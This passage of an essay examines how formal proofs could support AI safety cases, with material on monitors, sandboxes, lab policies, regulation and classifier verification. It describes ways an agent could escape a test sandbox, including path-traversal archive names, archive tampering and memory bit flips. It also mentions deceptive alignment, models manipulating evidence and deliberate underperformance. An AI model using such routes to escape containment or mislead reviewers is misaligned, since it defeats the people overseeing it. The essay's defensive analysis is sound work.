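                = 10^-5
```

The vertical bar means "given that". The calculation covers only the cases in which B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails. It then assumes the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The next step drops the words "given that B is imperfect", which is justified by the independence condition. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, so a fault in B should have no effect on whether A misses a random fraudulent payment.

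On average, one in 100,000 attempts at fraud would succeed, but this average understates the value of the proof. An ordinary system with the same failure rate would let through about ten of a million attempts. With B, there is a 99% chance that none of the million gets through, although in the remaining 1% of cases around 1,000 might.

An AI system may not meet the independence condition because, unlike a burst pipe in a nuclear plant, an agent might search for flaws in the safety systems. Suppose the agent can probe B, attempts fraud only if it finds a way around B, and then words the request so that A misses the fraud. A's failures now depend on B's flaws. In the worst case, the fraud succeeds whenever B is imperfect, so the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. The figure for A is also doubtful here, because the laboratory measured it on examples of fraud that its own testers invented.

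B must also be perfect with respect to the hazard, which is a stronger condition than matching its specification. If the agent can defraud the company by overpaying an approved supplier, B is imperfect even though its proof is valid. The 1 in 100 must therefore account for doubt about the specification.

Doubts about the two components can also be connected, for example if the same team misunderstood how the bank identifies accounts and built the mistake into both. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misunderstanding that defeats both components, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and multiplying gives almost no benefit. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number to allow for such shared doubts. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid having to estimate how the doubts are connected,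 but their result is more pessimistic.

A laboratory could reasonably use the product of the two numbers for accidents, such as an agent misreading the account number on an invoice. If the agent may be acting against the laboratory, it is safer to claim only the 1 in 100 from B.

### Where a proof helps each type of safety argument

Most proposed safety cases for frontier AI argue that the system is unable to cause serious harm, that external safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it is trustworthy. This classification comes largely from a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have based their own templates on it.

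Nobody can prove an inability argument outright, because nobody can formally state a claim such as "this language model cannot help design a pathogen." A proof can still help show that the test results apply to the deployed model. The developer's tests cover one set of weights, and it could prove that the program serving customers loads only that set. This prevents the embarrassing mistake of deploying different weights from those tested, but the argument still depends almost entirely on whether the tests revealed everything the model can do.

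Proofs are most useful in arguments about external safeguards, where the developer claims that the surrounding system would stop the model from causing harm. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions that reach it, but 10% of harmful actions never reach it because of timing errors in the software. Overall, it catches 85.5%. If the developer fixes the software and proves that every action reaches the monitor, the figure rises to 95%. The proof can't raise it above 95%, because the remaining 5% are harmful actions that reach the monitor but that it fails to flag.

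Proofs can currently do very little to support a trustworthiness argument, which is an argument that the model could cause harm but would not. Such an argument depends on properties such as honesty, which have no agreed formal definition, and the properties that researchers can prove about large networks are much weaker. Proofs about the surrounding software could show that nobody altered the training records or test logs, which would at least let reviewers rely on the evidence about the model's behaviour.

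As models become more capable, developers can rely less on the argument that a model is unable to cause harm. Models also get better at finding ways around safeguards, such as persuading an employee. More of the safety case then has to rest on the model's trustworthiness, where proofs help least.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of general-purpose networks, and they cite long-standing concerns about how useful and practical these methods are even for simpler software. They are right about networks so far, since the transformers in the 2026 verification contest had fewer than 100,000 parameters. The concerns about simpler software look outdated now that AI agents have helped verify an operating system kernel in 102 days.

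Their broader criticism, that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, matters more here. Aircraft engineers do test for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its development. A proof commissioned a month before release could easily invite the same criticism, because engineers would prove whatever was provable and then look for a claim that the result might support. If the developer starts from a list of hazards instead, it can choose a property that a hazard requires and design the software to make that property provable.

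They sketch such a case, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The sketch covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It supports the claim about each event with measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. A proof about the gateway would fit among the deployment measures against deceptive alignment. The proof would not help with the weapons risk, because the model could send a user dangerous instructions through the gateway in an ordinary reply.

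Safety engineers also expect somebody to take responsibility for the remaining risk. In the invented example, a named person at the laboratory would accept the other 80% or pay for further measures. British practice is to reduce each risk until more effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Proofs that take less effort would therefore change what a developer has to do. A developer could reasonably leave a gateway unverified when verifying it would have taken a team several years. If AI agents can do it in a few weeks, a developer that hasn't done it may need a good explanation.

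### Could proof carry most of the argument?

Some researchers want proof to play a far larger part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that an advanced AI system should have a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system's effects will be acceptable, or a bound on the probability that they won't. In the gateway example, people have to argue informally that blocking network traffic prevents a catastrophe. Dalrymple and colleagues want to make that step mathematical by modelling the catastrophe itself.

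Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make even stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which presents proof as the only path to controllable advanced AI. They imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus, hiring a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreading it with drones. In their view, provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. For instance, a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof that its product was safe.

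Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disputes that formal verification can give strong guarantees about AI's effects on the physical world. Dickson points out that structural engineers use models only to estimate whether a bridge will bear its load, and a formal guarantee goes far beyond an estimate. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require an accurate formal model of what it does in the human body, and biology has nothing close to that. Measurements of the real world are also too imprecise for strong proofs. Dickson did not expect AI to help much with these problems until it was too late.

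In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI theorem provers to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026. He thought this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. He also argued that engineers should design systems to be provable from the start.

Omohundro was right about theorem provers, and Dickson's pessimism about them has not held up. AI now writes proofs about real software on a scale that no human team could match. But Dickson's main objection still stands, because a better prover does not provide a model of the human body. A developer could prove something more modest, such as that a synthesiser makes only sequences that carry a valid digital signature from a screening service. That proof would be well worth having, because it would stop anyone from bypassing the screening by attacking the machine's software. Biologists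 would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous, and they could be wrong.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic takes roughly this middle position in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers verification an important part of the portfolio but warns against over-claiming. He also doubts that developers can stay safe by building AI that only answers questions. Anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. A proof that assumed the system would only answer questions would then no longer apply.

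ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* still describes a future in which people can trust AI to work without human oversight at every step. The programme now has one strand of long-term theory and another that applies today's methods to practical problems. Its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes, rests on the idea that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

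Keystone, one of the projects funded under that call, is building software with machine-checked guarantees for running language models. The software is meant to prevent attacks that take the service down and data leaks between customers whose requests share a graphics processor. Engineers can state both properties without modelling the human body or defining honesty. For a hospital that sends patient records to a language model, a proof that no other customer can read them could be among the most important evidence in the safety case. The same proof would count for much less in a case about catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist could get help from the model without reading anyone else's data.

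## Which AI laboratories and regulators ask for safety arguments, and could they accept a proof?

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all adopted policies under which they argue in writing that their riskiest models are safe enough. Laws in Europe and California required something similar. A developer could include a formal proof in any of these arguments, but AI has no equivalent of DO-333, the aviation standard that sets out the conditions a proof must meet and the tests it can replace.

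### What the laboratories ask of themselves

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI takes the position that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. OpenAI is still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice.

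According to 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover training, containment and monitoring. During training, people and AI agents look for faulty exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and they track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Containment means several layers of protection around the sandbox, constant red-teaming (attacks by people working for the defender), and tamper-proof records of agents' interactions. The monitoring system should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

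Two of these requirements are already close to formal specifications. Engineers know how to state exactly that no program can alter a log, and the automatic pause could become something like this, with an invented time limit:

> If a priority alert has gone unacknowledged for 15 minutes, no further training step runs until somebody acknowledges it.

A proof of this property would cover rare timing errors that red-teamers might never trigger. It would not show that the monitor raises an alert when it should, which OpenAI can measure only by testing. 卜 describes red-teaming as the source of evidence for containment and does not mention formal proof.

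In OpenAI's review process, a colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to answer it. If the argument included a proof about the sandbox, a good dissenter would probably accept the theorem and ask whether the formal model included every network card. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. This review happens before training starts or continues, so it partly answers the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model.

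OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets company leaders decide whether to release a model. They can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the evidence they use: tests of dangerous capabilities, red-teaming, outside experts and monitoring after release. OpenAI also uses a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The document doesn't mention formal verification, even in the part on security, where it would fit best. OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default, and checks its security with penetration tests, vulnerability scans and audits. Engineers could prove a property like the restriction on outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,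 from November, again relies on sandboxes, alignment tests, blocking and monitoring.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because a careful company that paused alone might hand the lead to less careful ones. The recommendations ask developers for "a strong argument", for example that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Such an argument would probably combine code review, limits on what models can access, tests of whether they could commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive. The list does not include proofs, but Anthropic says it has deliberately left open how a developer achieves safety and argues for it.

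Anthropic also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that they could manipulate the evidence. Anthropic does not present this as a reason to want proofs, but it is one, because a proof checker can recheck an AI's proofs, whereas reviewers have to trust or repeat any tests the AI reports.

Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models in Risk Reports, which it publishes with some parts removed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, links to one from August. The company aims to have outside experts review these reports. In an April update, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of its board, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

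Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its policy. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a capability level that could allow serious misuse, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before release. By the time GovAI published *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers had used them as a foundation for rules in Europe, California and New York.

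### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that follows the code has to write a report on each of its most capable models and justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI says its own justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. A proof already includes many of these conditions, because its assumptions have to be explicit.

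The code's examples of safety measures include techniques that give high-confidence quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, which is close to an invitation to use formal methods. Nobody has such a technique for a frontier model yet. Developers can produce proofs about the software around the model, but the example does not obviously cover them.

A developer that does not follow the code can show compliance by other adequate means, which the European Commission assesses. Aviation regulators similarly accept DO-178C as one means of compliance but not the only one. The Act shares a weakness with the aviation rules, because a developer can propose a proof but the Act gives no test of whether the proof is adequate.

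Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). It can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so it could have specialists examine a proof even if its own staff lacked the skill.

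The code sometimes lets developers do less work, but not on the basis of a proof. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. A proof might help a developer show that a safeguard had not become weaker, but the developer would still have to compare the models.

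California's SB 53 is also binding and covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

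Each company writes its own framework, so it could give credit for its own proofs. For instance, OpenAI could publish a rule that a verified gateway needs penetration tests once a year instead of every month. This would be legitimate if the framework still met the law's requirements. But outsiders would have little reason to accept that the proof can replace those tests, because the company would be setting the value of its own evidence.

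Two other California bills concern outside assessors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set requirements for AI auditors on registration, independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September, when they had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. Independence and accountability would help keep auditors honest, but auditors may still lack the training to understand a theorem. SB 813 is more relevant to formal evidence because whoever designates the assessors would have to decide what qualifies them.

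### Promises and proposals in Washington

The United States has no federal law that requires a safety argument for a frontier model, but it has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who specialises in testing models might therefore turn out to lack the skills that the standards require.

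Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which test what AI models can and will do, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

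An evaluator can assess a model's behaviour through an ordinary user's account, but needs more access to check whether the laboratory runs the same gateway software that the proof covers.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress but could advance when Democrats take control of both houses in January. The three main proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

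- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the closest of the three to aircraft certification.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Amodei has proposed five principles for a federal law. Three concern evidence: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast developers can advance AI, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei adds that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a law, a proof would not make a company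 immune from lawsuits, but it might still be useful in court as evidence that the company had taken care over one particular hazard.

### Who could check a proof?

In the National Security Agency's review of the AAMP7G processor, rerunning the proof was easier than confirming that it described the right device. An AI auditor would need at least one person who can read a language such as Rocq or Lean, someone who understands the laboratory's network, and permission to inspect the running system.

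The laboratories are probably the best equipped to assess a proof. Anthropic's own staff, for example, worked on its no-crash proofs for open-source libraries. But a laboratory cannot give an independent opinion about its own gateway. Outside assessors can, but those known for testing AI behaviour may have nobody who has ever reviewed a formal specification. They could hire people with that experience, though there are not many, and aviation has had trouble finding them too.

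| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges the evidence | Could they assess a proof? | Could a proof reduce another duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Voluntary, still developing | Senior leaders with individual vetoes | Probably, with in-house specialists | Only if the leaders agree |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Voluntary | Anthropic, with some outside review | Anthropic could; reviewers vary | Only by Anthropic's own decision |
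| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary | An internal governance body | Probably, with in-house specialists | Only if that body agrees |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a voluntary code | The European Commission | Yes, if it appoints suitable experts | Possibly, as an alternative means of compliance |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The developer first, then state bodies | State bodies would probably need outside help | Only if the developer's own framework allows it |
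| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | Depends on whom the companies hire | Unclear before the standards appear |
| Bills in Congress | Proposals | A new federal regulator | Depends on its staff | Would depend on the final law and its rules |

### Is there room for a proof, and would it earn credit?

Anthropic leaves the method open on the grounds that nobody can yet say in much detail which tests or safeguards a safe system will need. Rules this flexible allow a developer to submit a proof. Aviation gives this view some support, because Airbus got credit for proofs on the A380 when the standard contained little guidance on them.

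But few other companies managed it, and Airbus had an advantage that an AI developer lacks. Its proofs served the same purpose as a known set of unit tests, so the company and the regulator could discuss whether to drop those tests. Suppose an AI laboratory spends three months proving that no more than 1 gigabyte a day can leave its closed network. No rule lists the tests that this proof might replace. An aircraft maker would also have described the method in its plan, which the regulator, or an engineer authorised to act for it, would have reviewed before the work began. The laboratory may not learn how much its proof counts until somebody with a veto reads the finished safety case.

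Two reviewers could easily disagree about a safety argument. Anthropic admits that one organisation's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises proposals to halt a company's development if it can't persuade outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. They might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and it would be hard to write a standard that prevented this.

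This criticism is strong against a claim about a whole model but weaker against a claim about a gateway. Two auditors may have no way to settle whether an AI model is honest, but they can look at the formal model to settle whether the gateway proof covers a second network card. A standard for this narrower kind of evidence seems feasible even if Westover is right about safety cases in general. Westover also objects that these proposals overlook the theft of models and research from companies with poor security. Proofs about access control could help with that problem.

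Without stated criteria, then, a proof generally earns no credit in the aviation sense, at least from outside bodies. It can still be useful inside a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers mainly want permission to continue a training run, and they might get it sooner with a proof that addresses the dissent report's main objection to the sandbox. Laboratories therefore have some reason to produce proofs now, though probably only for software that their own reviewers already worry about.

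Without criteria, reviewers can also give a proof too much credit. A busy executive or auditor who hears that a computer has checked a proof of the sandbox's security may stop asking what "security" means in the theorem. They may then accept a valid proof of too weak a property, like the one satisfied by the elevator limiter that always returns 0.

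## What would rules for formal evidence in AI safety cases require?

Rules for formal evidence would state in advance what a laboratory must show about a proof and which tests it may then drop. While DO-333 was still a draft, Joyce thought it would very likely become a model for fields outside aviation. Two papers from 2026 contain some of what an AI version would need.

Lee and colleagues judge formal evidence by its soundness, its match with the real system, its coverage of critical properties, the qualification of the tools and the traceability of the assumptions. Tool qualification means the evidence a regulator requires before relying on a tool's output without checking it another way. The criteria have no pass mark, so two reviewers could apply them to the same proof and disagree.

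Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 112 studies they reviewed. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than another without setting a threshold, and many did not state how recent or independent their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring after deployment. The paper's own worked case concerns a government system in which an AI replaces one of the two people who score each tender. The evidence is a comparison on 200 synthetic tenders, so the case does not test the criteria for proofs. The two reviewers' scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% without it.

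Feakins and colleagues would probably be wary of any fixed rules for formal evidence. They criticise a suggestion that AI regulators turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its own system and change with it. That is a good reason not to prescribe the argument, but rules about evidence can be narrower. A laboratory would still choose its own claims and decide whether it needed a proof at all, as aircraft makers do.

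### Evidence that expires when the system changes

Aircraft software stays the same from one approved change to the next, but an AI laboratory may update its systems every week. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, proposes storing each safety result as a record that a computer can check. The record has six fields. Filled in for a proof about a program that unpacks compressed files, it might look like this:

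```
Property:     no memory errors
Description:  never reads or writes outside its own memory
Metric:       proof checker accepts the theorem
Value:        true
Evidence:     hash of the program, location of the proof
Context:      archives up to 100 MB, one thread, x86 processor
```

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file will almost certainly change the hash, so nobody can attach an old proof to a new program without being noticed. When a component changes, Zhao's system finds everything that depends on it and rechecks only those parts. An automatic gate then blocks the release if a required record is missing or out of date. The gate can also require a digitally signed review by a person, for matters that no metric captures.

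Monitoring continues after release. In Zhao's example, a chatbot that uses a collection of documents to answer questions starts with an error rate of 2%. The policy sets a limit of 3%, and the system automatically restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%.

The weak point is how Zhao combines records. When a laboratory merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, the system calculates a weighted average of 92%. Averaging works for documents but would be wrong for a proof. If a programmer adds an unverified library to a verified program, one bad write in the library can corrupt the whole program's memory. The theorem that the program is free of memory errors then no longer holds, even if the library is only a fifth of the code.

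Any rule for combining formal results needs its own proof of soundness, because even a cautious rule can be wrong. For two image classifiers that vote, Zhao suggests using the lower of their two robustness scores. Suppose one resists attacks on 80% of images and the other on 60%, and a tie counts as a failure. The rule would give 60%, but if the classifiers fail on different images, together they resist attacks on only 40%. Zhao has shown the system working only on a prototype and the chatbot example.

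### Ten objectives

The objectives below combine these two proposals with the conditions in DO-333. They are illustrative, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

| Objective | Avionics counterpart | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact claim | Requirements in a notation with exact meaning | The theorem, with a plain-language version that names the program, the inputs and the main exclusions |
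| 2. Review of the specification | Formal statement must be a conservative representation of the requirement | A written comparison with the hazard, plus an attempt to design a harmful program that satisfies the specification |
| 3. Justified assumptions | Description and justification of every assumption | A list with a check for each assumption, and a note on whether the AI could make it false |
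| 4. Match with the deployed build | Property preservation | Proof about the compiled program, or a separate argument about the compiler, and a matching hash on the running system |
| 5. Checker qualification | Tool qualification under DO-330 | A second, independently written checker accepts the proof, and both reject a set of deliberately faulty ones |
| 6. Share of hazards covered | Aircraft safety assessment and completeness of requirements | A hazard log that shows which hazards the property rules out and which it does not |
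| 7. Remaining tests | Tests of the integrated software on the target computer | A list of the tests dropped and kept, with a reason for each |
| 8. Independence | Verification by someone other than the developer | A signed review by a person who wrote neither the program nor the specification |
| 9. Re-verification after change | Change impact analysis | An automatic recheck of every affected proof before release |
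| 10. Disclosure | Data submitted to the regulator or available on request | Specification, proof, tool versions and failed attempts, all open to the assessor |

Objectives 3 to 6 are based on Lee and colleagues' criteria, which also include independence as a mark of good evidence. The hashes, signed reviews and automatic rechecks come from Zhao's records. Objectives 2 and 7 come from avionics. Three requirements are new: designing a harmful program that satisfies the specification, noting whether the AI could make an assumption false, and disclosing failed attempts.

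A proof that failed any of the first five objectives would earn no credit. For a proof that passed, the following rule, which is also new, would decide what it could replace:

> A laboratory may drop a test only if the theorem rules out every failure that the test could detect.

The rule is strict, but reviewers could apply it without estimating how much a proof is worth.

Qualifying the proof checker may be the hardest objective to meet by the avionics route. Formal tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA funded a study between 2014 and 2016 that simulated qualification for two of them, the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk. A small proof checker should be easier to qualify than a large analysis tool. The AI that searches for the proof would not need qualification, but a program that translates the software into a formal model would, because the checker cannot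 detect omissions in the translation.

### A proof about an agent's files

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests an AI agent on programming tasks in a sandbox. When the agent finishes, it packs its files into a compressed archive. An unpacking program outside the sandbox opens the archive so that a grading program can run the agent's code in a second sandbox. If the unpacking program had a memory error, the agent might be able to build an archive that took control of it. The laboratory proves that the unpacking program has no such errors.

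The exact claim is that, for every archive of up to 100 MB, this build of the unpacker never reads or writes outside its own memory. The claim that "the test environment is secure" would fail the first objective, because the theorem doesn't cover the rest of the environment or other kinds of attack.

To review the specification, somebody tries to think of a harmful unpacker that satisfies it, and can soon find one. An archive stores a name for each file, and a name can include "..", which means the folder above. If an unpacker doesn't check names, extracting a file called `../../grader/run` will write outside the output folder and overwrite the grading program, without any memory error. The laboratory could fix the unpacker and prove a second property, that every file it writes ends up inside the output folder.

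The proof assumes that the archive is no larger than 100 MB, so another program must reject larger archives before the unpacker opens them. It also assumes that the archive doesn't change while the unpacker reads it. To check that the deployed build is the one the proof covers, the laboratory compares the hash of the program in the theorem with the hash of the program running on its servers.

Suppose that the hazard log lists six ways for the agent to affect something outside its environment:

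- a memory error in the unpacker
- a file name that leads out of the folder
- a bug in the operating system's kernel
- a password that somebody left in the environment
- an open network connection
- a member of staff who runs the agent's code elsewhere

The first theorem rules out one of the six, which could account for more than a sixth of the risk or much less.

The next table applies the rule on dropping tests.

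| Work on the unpacker | What happens after the proof |
|---|---|
| Code review to find memory errors | The laboratory can drop it |
| Fuzzing to find memory errors | It can drop most of this, but fuzzing also finds inputs that make the program hang, so a shorter run stays |
| Tests that the right files come out | They stay, because an unpacker that produced nothing would satisfy the theorem |
| Tests with misleading file names | They stay until the laboratory proves the second property |
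| Tests with archives that expand enormously | They stay, since a 100 MB archive can expand about a thousandfold and fill the disk |
| Attacks on the whole environment by a red team | They stay, though the team can spend less time on memory errors in the unpacker |

In aviation, Moy and Ledinot classify freedom from such errors as a robustness requirement, so the proof would mainly replace robustness tests. The laboratory would still need structural coverage, because only tests provide evidence that the unpacker produces the right files.

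For the two most critical levels of software, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( )* (2017) recommends that developers consider run-time protection, because static analysis alone may not be adequate. The laboratory could follow this advice by allowing the unpacker to write to only one folder, which would also block the trick with file names.

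None of this supports a claim about the model's intentions. The theorem holds for every archive, whether it came from an honest agent, a hostile one, or a program that produced random bytes. Reviewers who believed before the proof that there was a 10% chance the agent would try to escape should still believe it afterwards. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims that rest on external controls from claims that rest on the model's own dispositions. The proof supports a claim of the first kind, and it is useful because it holds even if the reviewers are wrong about the agent.

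### A bound on a small safety classifier

The same objectives give a much less favourable result for a classifier that blocks harmful requests. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove properties of three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. The classifiers were based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The researchers collected the lists of numbers for 10,000 texts known to be harmful, drew a box around them, and tried to prove that the classifier would block every point in the box.

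Only one corner of the box needs checking. Suppose there are two numbers and *z* = 2*a* − *b* − 1. If *a* lies between 1.5 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the lowest total comes from the lowest *a* and the highest *b*:

```
z = 2 × 1.5 - 1 - 1 = 1
score = 1 / (1 + e^-1) ≈ 0.73
```

With a threshold of 0.5, this proves that the classifier blocks the whole box. If *a* could fall to 0.9, the lowest score would be about 0.45 and the proof would fail.

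The proof failed for all three classifiers, including when the researchers used several smaller boxes. Some of the harmful texts they had started from scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. A single box around all the samples had to include these texts, so it could not have passed.

Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With lower thresholds, GPT-2's figure rose to 98% and BERT's to 100%. But a classifier that blocked everything would also score 100%, and the lower thresholds made GPT-2 block 83 of 100 harmless texts in the test set, and BERT 59.

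BERT's 100% is also misleading because the model still missed some of the known harmful texts. The figure describes the fitted distribution, which real texts do not follow exactly.

If a laboratory did obtain a proof for one of the boxes, it would show that the classifier's last step blocks every point in that box, but not that the classifier blocks harmful requests, because nobody knows whether a rephrased request lands inside the box. The proof covers neither the rest of the network, which turns the text into numbers, nor floating-point rounding. It may also cover only some of the hazards, since Kezins and colleagues point out that any kind of harm missing from the samples, such as help with weapons, gets no certificate.

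The laboratory could therefore drop very few tests. It would no longer have to check the last step on points inside the box, but it would still have to red-team the classifier with new texts. If it retrained the classifier, it would have to redraw the boxes and repeat every proof. The bound would not count as evidence for claims about the intentions of the main language model, which is a separate network.

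The failed proofs were still useful because they led the researchers to look for harmful texts that the classifiers had missed. The researchers could not turn a point in the box back into a sentence, so they searched the original samples.

### No complete requirements

DO-333 relies on a complete set of requirements, and nobody can write one for a general-purpose model. The lack of a complete set matters less for some of the software around the model. *DesCert* (2022), a proposal for designing software with certification in mind, distinguishes generic properties, which include the absence of common kinds of defect, from specific properties, which depend on what the software is for. Freedom from memory errors is generic, so the laboratory could prove it without listing everything the unpacker should do.

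A gateway or a permission check has few enough requirements for engineers to write them all down and apply DO-333's completeness check. No such check exists for the model. The sixth objective reduces this problem by tying each proof to a named hazard, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody has listed. AI laboratories would need something comparable to aviation's separate safety assessment, which no rule about proofs can replace.

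### An adversary that looks for mistakes

Aircraft sensors do not produce readings in order to make the software fail. Aviation deals with deliberate attacks mainly through separate security standards, which were still developing in 2022. The American aerospace industry's trade association was then waiting for guidance from a joint committee on how a change to an aircraft affects its security, including for aircraft whose earlier changes had never involved a security review (AIA, 2022).

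The third objective partly addresses this problem by requiring engineers to mark every assumption that the agent could make false, and to enforce it instead of estimating how often it fails. In the unpacker case, the agent controls the size of the archive, so a program has to enforce the size limit. The agent might also leave a process running that alters the archive while the unpacker reads it, which the laboratory can prevent by first copying the archive to a place where the agent can't write. On some memory chips, a program that reads memory locations very rapidly can flip nearby bits that it has no permission to change, so the unpacker should run on a different machine from the agent.

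This works only for attacks that somebody has thought of. No rule can make engineers list the others, and a very capable model may find one. Red-teaming with the strongest available model would help, unless the model deliberately underperformed.

AI systems may also write the specification, which gives them a chance to leave something out. An independent person can check a one-page specification line by line. For a specification that runs to thousands of lines, such as a formal description of a processor, the eighth objective offers much weaker protection.

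### Frequent changes

Avionics already has a method for deciding what to verify again. The FAA requires a change impact analysis when a developer modifies approved software, and its best-practice advice extends the analysis to new tool versions, a different processor, changed configuration data, and unedited parts that the change affects.

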